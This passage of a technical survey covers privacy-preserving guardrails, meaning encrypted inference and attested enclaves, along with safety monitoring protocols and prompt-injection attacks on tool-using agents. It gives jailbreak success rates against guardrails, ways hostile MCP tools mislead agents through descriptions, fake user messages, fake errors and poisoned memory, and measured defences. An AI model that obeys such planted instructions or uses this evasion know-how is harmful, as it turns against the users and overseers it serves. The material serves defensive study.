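| Harmless prompts refused | – | 1.83% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Extra memory | – | About 140 GiB, or none if shared | About 5 GiB | About 110 GiB |
| Added delay | – | None | None | None |

Llama Guard was the only check that helped much, and about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without a check still got past it. It cut the success rate of GCG, which searches automatically for text that breaks a model's refusals, from 13% to 2%. But it stopped only one of the 98 ActorAttack sessions that had succeeded without a check. ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns. JBShield rejected 23% of the attacks, but all of those would have failed anyway, so its low rate of false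 refusals is not a reason to use it.

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases, so encryption isn't the cause of these weak results. A provider could use a better guardrail in the same scheme.

The guardrails added no delay because they ran on the second chip and finished before the model generated its 200 tokens. Llama Guard can also share the main model's ciphertexts, which removes the extra memory but reduces the number of requests the server can handle at once from sixteen to eight.

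### What the provider gives up

Users can remove a hook on a laptop but not this check, and the provider still learns nothing about the prompt. However, the client sees every refusal and can try again, while the provider can't tell a persistent attacker from an ordinary customer. The provider therefore can't ban or investigate attackers, or use failed jailbreaks to improve the guardrail. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time, though real attempts aren't independent. The provider can defend against repeated attempts only by limiting everyone's requests.

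The client can't be relied on to decrypt the verdict and report it, because an attacker could lie. Reporting decrypted results could also expose honest users' secret keys. Kanpak and Unat note that a known attack on approximate schemes such as CKKS recovers the secret key from these results, so their client never returns any.

HE-Guardrail assumes that the client follows the protocol, even if it chooses a harmful prompt. A modified client could encrypt vectors that match no token, just as a caller can with prompt embeddings. The server could test under encryption whether each vector represents a real token and multiply the result into g. With Llama Guard, the server should also build both models' inputs from a single encrypted copy of the prompt. If the client supplied a separate input for each model, it could send the guardrail a harmless one.

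Encryption alone doesn't guarantee an unaltered answer, so users have to trust the server to run the right computation. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. A server that broke it couldn't read the prompt, but it could run a weaker model or replace the answer with its own text.

Privacy also depends on the security of CKKS, which relies on a mathematical problem called Ring-LWE being hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE much faster than earlier methods when the problem is large enough. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says the attack is far from breaking the US encryption standards based on related problems. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains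 that the speedup appears only at an extremely large "ring degree", a measure of the problem's size, and that the standards use ring degrees of 256 to 1,024.

Kanpak and Unat use a ring degree of 65,536. The reassurance about the standards doesn't automatically extend to their encryption, though this doesn't mean it is broken. A server could also store encrypted prompts and decrypt them later if a practical attack appears.

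### How slow encrypted inference is

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, April 2026) put encrypted inference at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference. It has since become faster, at least for reading the prompt. In 2025, *Cerium* took 370 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on one H100, compared with 0.03 seconds without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds, which is still about 3,000 times slower than without encryption.

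| System | Hardware | Time for a 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | One H100 | 0.03 s |
| *Cerium* | One H100 | 370 s |
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |

Writing the answer takes much longer, because each token needs its own pass. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generates a token with Llama 3 8B in just under 100 seconds, so a 200-token answer takes about five and a half hours. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, is 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than Cachemir.

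Cachemir's figure doesn't include choosing the token under encryption, which HE-Guardrail requires. With that step, Kanpak and Unat report 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. For Llama 3 8B, they project about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token, or more than three days for 200 tokens. Faster software could shorten this considerably, since You et al. complete a bootstrap in 19 milliseconds instead of 368 on the same kind of chip, though with different settings. HE-Guardrail reports the added delay but not the total response time.

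*Cerium* suggests uses that can tolerate these delays, such as a hospital assessing genetic risk or a law firm searching a client's documents. The provider would usually have a contract with a known organisation in these cases, so it has less need for a guardrail that works without seeing the prompt. The need is greatest with anonymous users of a chat service, who won't wait hours for a reply. A provider that wants to keep their conversations private at normal speed has to use enclaves and trust the hardware.

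## Private clouds where the operator cannot read the conversation

A private cloud runs the whole model inside an enclave, whereas AEGIS puts only a relay there. The company that owns the machine should be unable to read the prompt or the answer.

Unlike homomorphic encryption, this approach can add very little delay. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured just under 1% added delay in a research prototype running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

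### How a request reaches Apple's machines

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request:

1. The phone asks a load balancer, which spreads work over the servers, for machines that could take the request. The balancer returns a small subset. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a compromised machine.
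2. The phone checks the certificate and attestation of each machine. The fingerprint of the machine's software must match a release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt and settings so that only the machines that passed can decrypt them.
4. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple. It carries a single-use credential that shows the sender may use the service without revealing who the sender is.
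5. A machine decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The machines have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave them. The storage encryption keys change at every restart, so data left from before the restart cannot be read.

Apple promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it. A malicious release could therefore handle requests before outsiders had inspected it, but Apple couldn't later hide that the release had existed.

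### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began running some requests on Google's cloud, including those that involve complex reasoning or tool use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these machines combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple still approves all the software.

Until then, Apple had designed the chips, written the operating system and run the data centres. The trusted computing base now also includes hardware and firmware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple includes the host software beneath the enclave in this base too, because it doesn't rely on the enclave alone to stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing.

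Apple added two safeguards. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must rest on keys from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key isn't enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only, verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, which should stop an attacker from breaking a chip in a private laboratory and passing it off as part of the service. A second vendor helps only where both must vouch for a component, and it adds risk where a fault in either vendor's part is enough to expose data. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during the summer preview.

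### Meta's version and its audit

Meta's Private Processing works in much the same way and runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Meta first used it for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with Meta AI.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that eligible researchers can inspect the programs but not the models or system prompts, which appear in the public log only as digests (short fingerprints). A phone can therefore confirm that the model is one Meta has logged, even though its weights are secret. Replay can't give users that assurance for a secret model. But outsiders can't examine the model or prompt behind a digest.

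The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that left the attestation valid while the protection failed. In one, some settings were loaded after the hardware had computed the enclave's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used them to load hostile code. The same kind of gap could let an operator switch off a guardrail without changing the fingerprint. In another, the attestation contained no fresh number from the phone, so an attacker who extracted an enclave's keys once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely.

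Meta fixed both problems. In total, it fixed 16 issues, partly addressed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. Christakis and Swire, in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), write that Meta remedied all eight serious issues before launch. That seems too generous, because one of the eight, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from source and get the same fingerprint, and Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge in April 2026.

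### What is left for a safety check to read

An ordinary provider can scan conversations, send suspicious ones to staff and ban repeat offenders. Christakis and Swire summarise the problem for a private cloud as "cannot read, cannot moderate", though they add that automated checks can continue inside the enclave. There are four places for a check:

| Where the check runs | What it can read | Who can get around it | What the company learns |
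|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Prompt and answer | An owner who alters the phone | Nothing, unless the phone reports it |
| In the model's training | Prompt and answer so far | A user with a working jailbreak | Nothing |
| In a guardrail inside the enclave | Prompt and answer | A user whose text fools the guardrail | Nothing, or only a verdict |
| In metadata outside the enclave | Number, size and timing of requests | A user who stays within the limits | The metadata |

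Apple's published design concentrates on privacy, and Apple doesn't mention a check for misuse in its June 2026 announcement. The models' trained refusals would still work inside the enclave, and Apple may run other checks there without describing them. The single-use credentials keep out people who aren't entitled to use the service, regardless of what their requests contain. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that Apple attaches an 8-bit fraud signal when it issues these credentials. The signal can take 256 values, and Apple doesn't disclose what they mean.

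Meta says more explicitly that some models in the enclave may classify their inputs, and that it conceals the size of the traffic to these classifiers because the size could reveal their results. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the summary feature, including an "Output Guard" model that checks whether summaries meet Meta's standards. Christakis and Swire name further classifiers, such as Llama Guard 2, but their source is a general Meta post about Llama 3, so it is unclear whether those run in the enclave. Meta staff can read a conversation only if a user reports it.

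A safety verdict can leak even if it is never sent outside the private cloud. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that the system didn't mask the size of the model's output. Refusals tend to be short, so an observer might recognise one from the length of the encrypted answer.

Meta's enclaves also keep nothing between requests, so the phone sends the whole conversation again each time. A tampered app could leave out earlier turns or invent replies in which the model had already agreed to help. Meta issues credentials only to genuine WhatsApp apps, which makes this harder. The enclave could also authenticate each reply it sends and reject any history containing a reply it didn't authenticate.

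OpenAI has described plans for a design in which automated classifiers would check conversations and might pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. People could then still intervene, but the secrecy of a conversation would depend on what the classifiers flag.

### Guardrails that the hardware vouches for

A provider can include the guardrail in the code that the enclave attests. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy* at USENIX Security 2026 that this kind of infrastructure can support strong guardrails without routine human access to conversations. Tetali called this an open area and listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

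*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes regulating how conversations are processed instead of reading them. Every request would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, and the hardware would attest that this code was running. A flagged conversation could go to a second private system for a decision. An auditor would inspect the code without needing to see any conversations. Gloria Z wrote the paper as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

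Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working example for a different threat, in which a developer advertises a guardrail but doesn't run it. They put an open-source guardrail in an Amazon enclave, then loaded the developer's private agent. For each answer, the enclave signs the guardrail's fingerprint together with a hash of the request and response. All 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the response failed verification.

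The enclave slowed the guardrail and the agent by 25% to 38%, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The overhead came from encryption and from routing network traffic through proxies, since the agent's model ran elsewhere. The machine also cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety, and their results support the warning. The content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The enclave also obtained Llama Guard's verdicts through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the attestation proved that the program had requested a verdict but not that the right classifier had supplied it. Running the classifier inside the enclave would fix this.

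Attestation also describes only one virtual machine, and the computer's owner could start another without the filters. Gloria Z estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, a hidden 1% could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. An unfiltered machine matters less to users of a private cloud, because their phones won't connect to a machine that can't attest. But someone with access to the unfiltered machine could misuse the model.

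Controlling access to the weights is a partial remedy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes key services that release a decryption key only to an enclave with the right attestation. A provider could distribute its weights only in encrypted form and require the fingerprint of a program that includes the guardrail. A cloud host that removed the guardrail would then be unable to decrypt the model. The provider could still remove the guardrail itself, because it decides which fingerprints the key service accepts.

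### A monitoring plan that both sides sign

Business customers sometimes buy "zero data retention", which means the provider deletes conversations immediately, so it can check only one request at a time. If the provider keeps the data, the customer has to trust it to search only for misuse. The same classifier can search for biological weapons or for political opinions, depending on its instructions, which the customer can't see.

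*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that both sides sign the instructions. *Auditor in a box*, a post by one of the designers, sets out the steps:

1. The customer and the provider agree on a plan and sign it. The plan specifies which questions the provider may ask about the conversations, which models and code will answer them, and what form the output may take.
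2. An enclave generates a pair of keys. It publishes the encryption key with its attestation and seals the decryption key so that only the same program on the same chip can recover it.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. To monitor, the provider submits the plan, the encrypted conversations and its questions. The enclave compares each question with the plan and rejects any outside the agreed scope before it runs.
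5. An open model answers the permitted questions inside the enclave.
6. A final filter releases only the agreed output, which can be as little as one yes or no. Changing the scope requires new signatures from both sides.

In the prototype's example, an AI company may ask what percentage of a user's conversations concern work. A model checks that the question is within the plan, and a separate step classifies the conversations. The filter then searches the result for personal details and blocks figures based on fewer than three items, and the company receives only the totals.

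A customer who thinks a flag is wrong can appeal by correcting the data that caused it, such as a misspelled name, or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear up the mistake. The enclave evaluates either kind of appeal. A public ledger records successful and failed appeals, so a customer who keeps trying small changes until one works leaves a record of the attempts.

Step 3 has a weakness if the provider uses ordinary servers, because the provider handles the conversation in plain text before encrypting it. The protocol limits what the provider can do with the stored copy, but doesn't stop it from making another. Combining the protocol with a private cloud would fix this, since the enclave that runs the model could encrypt the conversation before anything left the enclave.

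The prototype runs in a real enclave but isn't secure enough to use. Anyone can log in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a reason to break it has tested it. The design is most plausible for a company that can negotiate a contract. An individual user of a chat service would probably have to accept a plan the provider had written.

### Attackers who can study the guardrail

Attackers can also inspect any guardrail that is open to users. Someone with a copy of an open classifier can try thousands of prompts on a private computer and submit only one that works. *Auditor in a box* suggests two defenses. The enclave could choose at random among several approved models, so that an attack has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter, with read-only access and a tightly limited output.

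An attested guardrail can also be private, contrary to the objection's assumption. Attestation needs only a fingerprint, and Meta already logs fingerprints of models it keeps private. Users do need to inspect the code around the guardrail. If that code can use a verdict only to block an answer and never sends the verdict out, a secret guardrail can't reveal their conversations, whatever it looks for. It could still refuse legitimate requests for reasons outsiders can't examine.

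Secrecy is therefore reasonable for a guardrail that only blocks. It slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because they can still probe the service. Secrecy is harder to accept for a classifier that reports to the provider. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* points out that a closed model could raise false alarms to signal something else in the data. The comment suggests a majority vote among five models from auditors in five countries, so that at least three would have to collude.

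### Misuse that develops slowly

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and a guardrail that keeps no record of past conversations will miss the pattern. Anonymous credentials make the pattern harder to detect, because even the enclave can't link two sessions from the same person.

The signed monitoring plan addresses this with encrypted records, which weakens privacy somewhat. Under Apple's design, an attacker who breaks into a machine finds only the requests it is processing, whereas one who obtained the key to an archive could read everything in it. A provider could limit the damage by changing the key often and destroying old ones, but it could then no longer look for patterns that develop slowly. Keeping records for a few weeks would be a sensible compromise for business customers. A consumer service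 that promises to keep nothing would break that promise by keeping even an encrypted archive.

The missing records also affect courts and the police. Christakis and Swire note that a provider that can't read conversations can report fewer threats and knows less that a plaintiff could cite. They expect arguments about responsibility to shift to the design of the classifiers and refusals, since there will be no individual conversations to review.

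### How much a verdict can reveal

A plan has to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer, because twenty yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Even a single bit can be sensitive if it reveals, for example, that a named employee asked about an illness.

Passing whole conversations to reviewers reveals far more than a one-bit flag does. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations contain a serious threat, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 90 real threats and about 10,000 false positives, so more than 99% of the private conversations they read would be harmless. *Auditor in a box* suggests that a good appeals process allows a more sensitive classifier. That works when only the flag is released, but an appeal can't restore privacy once somebody has read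 the conversation.

A provider could also widen the escalation criteria later. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* asks what would stop a company that can see some conversations from extending its access to others, and calls for verifiable reports of how often the company uses this access. The protocol addresses this with a second signature, which protects a customer with bargaining power. Other customers rely on the public log, which is a weaker safeguard. If the classifier's instructions are private, a new fingerprint in the log shows that the software changed but not how. The provider should therefore publish the rules for escalation even if it keeps the classifier secret, and have the enclave count the escalated cases.

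### Physical attacks on enclaves

Everything above assumes that the hardware keeps data secret. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that researchers in 2025 used less than $1,000 of equipment to break the protections of AMD, Intel and NVIDIA enclaves. The equipment sits between the processor and its memory and captures the encrypted data passing between them. Some enclaves always encrypt the same value at the same memory location in the same way, so an observer can find patterns in the encrypted data.

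AMD's published threat model excludes some attacks that tamper with memory while the machine is running, and NVIDIA's excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". These exclusions may be reasonable for a company that rents machines from a trusted cloud, but they are a serious weakness when the enclave is supposed to protect users from the operator, who has physical access to the machines.

The worst outcome is the theft of a key that signs attestations. Gloria Z notes that anyone with such a key could in principle produce valid reports for any code. A phone would then send its prompt to an unprotected machine, and a proof that a guardrail had run would be worthless. Misuse by ordinary users is less of a concern here, because they can't reach the hardware.

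Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify other weak points. Data passes between the main processor and the AI chips, so the protection must cover both. Debugging tools and performance counters can expose what happens inside the enclave, and an insecure backup can expose the weights without any attack on the enclave. Meta acknowledges that the memory of its NVIDIA chips and the links between them are unencrypted. It considers interception difficult because of the chips' packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

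Companies can make physical attacks harder and less useful. Apple photographs the components of its machines in high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks before a machine enters service. Meta logs which processors its system may trust. Both companies also prevent operators from choosing whose requests reach a particular machine, so an attacker who compromises one gets the conversations of random users. This is good protection for someone an attacker wants to target, such as a journalist or dissident, but it doesn't help the users whose requests happen to reach that machine.

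The standard is higher for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the research organisation RAND, which recommends enclaves protected against physical attacks. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, written in late 2025, identified no general-purpose enclave that could withstand an attacker with $10,000 to spend.

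## Agents that take in text from outside tools

A private cloud can keep its operator from reading or altering a conversation, but it can't guarantee that what an agent reads is trustworthy. When an agent opens a web page or calls an outside tool, a stranger's text enters the model's input. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them, even when the code running it has been attested.

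### The harness loop and the Model Context Protocol

The harness runs the model in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request and all the results so far. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the tool list and the way the harness runs outside tools. Anthropic proposed it in November 2024, and Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, list OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the hundreds of companies that soon announced support. A tool's operator runs an MCP server. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of arguments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, write what the model computes as

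LLM(p ⊕ T, q, O)

Here p is the system prompt, T is the list of tool names and descriptions, q is the user's request, O is the sequence of results so far, and ⊕ joins two texts. The operator of an MCP server therefore writes part of T and part of O.

Suppose the developer who wants auth.ts fixed has connected a documentation server. Its description enters the system prompt before the developer types anything.

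### Instructions and data in one stream

A well-written database program sends its commands and a customer's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model instead receives everything as one sequence of tokens, any of which can influence what it writes next. The harness can put markers around a tool's result, but the markers are tokens too, and although the model is trained to take account of them, nothing forces it to. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, calls this weakness instruction-data confusion.

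When an agent takes in text from outside tools, its model is a poor enforcement point. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, but an attacker can write part of the input on which the model bases its decision.

The loop also turns one party's output into another's input. A page from the documentation server can affect the command the model sends to the shell, or the arguments it sends to a second company's server. The second company receives a well-formed request from a legitimate agent and can't tell that the first company's text shaped it. The effect can also come much later, because an agent may save a poisoned note in its memory and read it again in another session. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore distinguish when an attacker inserts text from when that text takes effect.

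The user is the victim in these attacks. A hostile tool has to mislead the model, unlike a router that alters calls in transit, so the model's training can help protect the user.

### Where a hostile tool can act

Zhang and colleagues collected 304 benign tools from a public MCP directory and modified them to produce 405 malicious ones. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as stopping a running program, to make about 2,000 test cases. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers then checked the workspace to see whether the attacker had succeeded.

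A hostile tool's description can contain instructions, which enter the model's context even if the model never calls the tool. An attacker can also make the model more likely to select the tool by giving it a name close to a legitimate tool's or by praising it in the description. The tool can request arguments that it doesn't need. Its response can be disguised as a message from the user, or as an error that the agent can fix only by following certain steps. A legitimate tool can also return a document in which somebody else has planted instructions.

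Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average across the ten models tested. The table gives the success rates of single-method attacks.

| Where the attack enters | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Request for an unnecessary argument | 76.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Response posing as the user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 91.8% |
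| Response posing as an error | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The attack with the highest rate, 76.5%, may be the mildest. In the benchmark's example, a tool that looks up national parks also requests the name of the model the agent runs on. A model has little reason to keep its own name secret, so this rate doesn't show that models would reveal a password as readily. The figures for retrieved documents are the least certain because they are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model.

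Zhang and colleagues tested the tricks for getting an agent to choose a hostile tool only in combination with a second attack. When the second attack was a false error, the combination succeeded in 30.4% of cases with a self-praising description and 14.6% with a similar name. Because the second attack was the same in both cases, praise was probably the more effective way to get the agent to choose the tool.

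### Why capable models were misled more often

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Their figures support this as a tendency, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the ten models between the share of user tasks completed under attack and the share of attacks that succeeded. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate on both, at 86.4% and 60.9%.

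Part of this pattern reflects the models' ability to call tools more than their judgement. The attacker's goals also require correct tool calls, so a weak model can fail at the attack for the same reason it fails at the user's task. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 34.1% of user tasks, so its low attack success rate of 19.7% is poor evidence that it resists manipulation.

GPT-5 doesn't fit the tendency. It completed 84.3% of user tasks, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks succeeded only 37.2% of the time. It almost never followed instructions in tool responses disguised as user messages or errors, yet it followed instructions in tool descriptions in nearly half of cases. A plausible explanation is that training made it resist instructions in tool results but follow those in the system prompt, the most trusted position, which is where an MCP client puts tool descriptions. If so, a harness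 could avoid giving outside descriptions this authority by keeping them out of the system prompt and labeling them as third-party text.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers train models to rank sources of instructions. The system prompt usually comes first and the user second, and the model should treat text from tools as information only. OpenAI trains its models against attacks from GPT-Red, a model that automatically searches for prompt injections that work.

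This training has worked better against attacks from users than against attacks that arrive through tools. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive through a tool. The less capable GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on indirect attacks, failing on 2.94%.

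The next generation improved on this considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in internal tests. This is strong evidence that more capable models need not be easier to mislead. In another test, agents came across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

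Outside attackers had more success. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, operated a computer or called tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 0.21% success rate per attempt for OpenAI's own attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist.

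An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer's graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, and added safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. A success rate is therefore of little use without the setting and the number of attempts.

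After training, a known kind of attack rarely works, but training doesn't limit what a new attack can do. Even a low failure rate adds up when an attacker can reach many agents. If somebody planted instructions in a popular code library and 100,000 agent sessions read them, a 0.21% failure rate would mean 210 redirected sessions. OpenAI's tests don't measure how often real breaches happen, though, and this attacker might do better or worse than GPT-Red.

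### Screening the text before the model reads it

A harness can also treat a tool's result before passing it on. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, sets up three such defences:

- **Hardening the prompt.** The harness puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only what is inside them. This still relies on the model to obey.
- **Rewriting.** A model restates the tool's result as neutral facts before the agent sees it, but preserves code, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly. A coding agent needs these preserved, but instructions hidden in a code comment might then survive as well.
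- **Classification.** A separate guard model decides whether the text is trying to override instructions or cause malicious behaviour. If it flags the text, the agent receives a fixed placeholder instead.

A guard model can run in the harness or at the provider. The harness is the better place to record where each text came from, because it calls the tools. The provider receives only what the harness has written into the prompt.

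Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a detector that uses an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on records of risky tool use. On average, it cut the share of successful attacks from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also cut the share of completed user tasks from 56.5% to 48.9%. Blocking itself explains some of the lost tasks, because a call fails when the detector removes an argument that the tool requires, even if the task doesn't need it.

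Zhang and colleagues weigh the two effects by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. Without the detector, GPT-5 scores 0.843 × 0.628 = 0.53. With the detector, its score dropped to 0.47, because the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 37.2% to 33.4% while the share of tasks completed fell from 84.3% to 70.1%. The average score over all ten models rose slightly, from 0.337 to 0.349. The score gives equal weight to finishing tasks and resisting attacks. An operator whose agent can delete customer records might accept many failed tasks to block a few more attacks, but even then, a detector that leaves 28.7% of attacks working can't be the main defence.

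*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) automatically searches for the best set of checks for a particular model and field of work by adding and removing defences. Screening text for attacks worked only when the protected model could recognise the attack. For weaker models, the auditor missed the same attacks as the model it protected, and the search selected checks on the agent's actions instead.

In one financial test, an injection in a tool description changed a user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. The harness didn't detect the injected text, but it rejected the sale because the user had asked for a purchase. A detector can miss an attack it doesn't recognise, so finding nothing doesn't show that the input is safe. Comparing the action with the user's request can work even when the attack goes unrecognised. CaMeL and other designs that enforce rules outside the model rely on the same advantage.

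### Signed tool descriptions

A signature on a tool description works like a provider's signature on an answer. The publisher signs the name, description and argument list, and the harness checks the signature before showing them to the model. A valid signature shows who published the description and that nobody has changed it since, but the description can still be harmful because a hostile publisher can sign one too.

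In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker runs the MCP server and publishes the tools openly, so most of the hostile descriptions could carry valid signatures. Signing would still help against tools with similar names. If the developer had approved one publisher's key for the documentation tool, the harness could reject an impostor signed with another key.

A publisher could offer a harmless tool, wait until developers had installed it, and then add instructions to its description. The new description would also have a valid signature, so the harness should store a hash of the approved version and ask the developer to approve the description again if it changes. These checks don't cover what the tool returns, so a tool with an accurate, signed and unchanged description can still send a hostile response.

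Other designs sign each request to use a tool rather than the tool's description. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into a manifest recording the user's task, the tool, the permitted scope and the time. The system checks the manifest against a policy, signs it, and verifies the signature before the tool runs. It fails closed, so it never signs a manifest that breaks any rule. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests.

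This stops an outsider from altering or repeating a request. Like a provider's signature, it doesn't help if the model has already been misled, and any protection in that case comes from the policy. Jamshidi and colleagues say they don't aim to secure the model's reasoning, and they exclude a fully compromised model runtime from their threat model.

### Which layer stops the attacks

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because the harness blocks the action, and most benchmarks count both the same way. Many defences have also not been tested directly. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack, but researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them.

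Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated the layers by recording everything that passed between the harness and the model. The study paired three harnesses with five models from Chinese developers and ran three versions of an attack 20 times each on every pair, for 900 runs. Each version tried to get the agent to install a program that would let the attacker control the machine. The attack arrived in messages from another agent, through Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), but it exploits the same weakness as an attack through MCP.

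The model refused outright in 50.1% of runs and stopped partway in another 13.8%. The harness blocked the attack in 9.1%, and the attack succeeded in 27.0%. The model therefore stopped 575 of the 657 failed attacks, or 88%. The harness came into play only when the model had complied, and it blocked 82 of those 325 attacks, or 25%.

This seems to credit the model with nearly all the protection, but its refusals depended heavily on the harness. All three harnesses used the same five models and faced the same attacks:

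| Harness | What it adds to an A2A message | Model refused outright | Stopped partway or blocked | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | A warning not to trust it | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | A note of where it came from | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | Nothing | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

The harnesses differ in other ways too, so Han tested the warnings separately in Hermes, using one model and one version of the attack. The test also covered tools and the agent's memory, where Hermes normally adds no warning.

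| How the attack reached the model | Succeeded without a warning | Succeeded with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Hostile MCP tool, already installed | 95% | 0% |
| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

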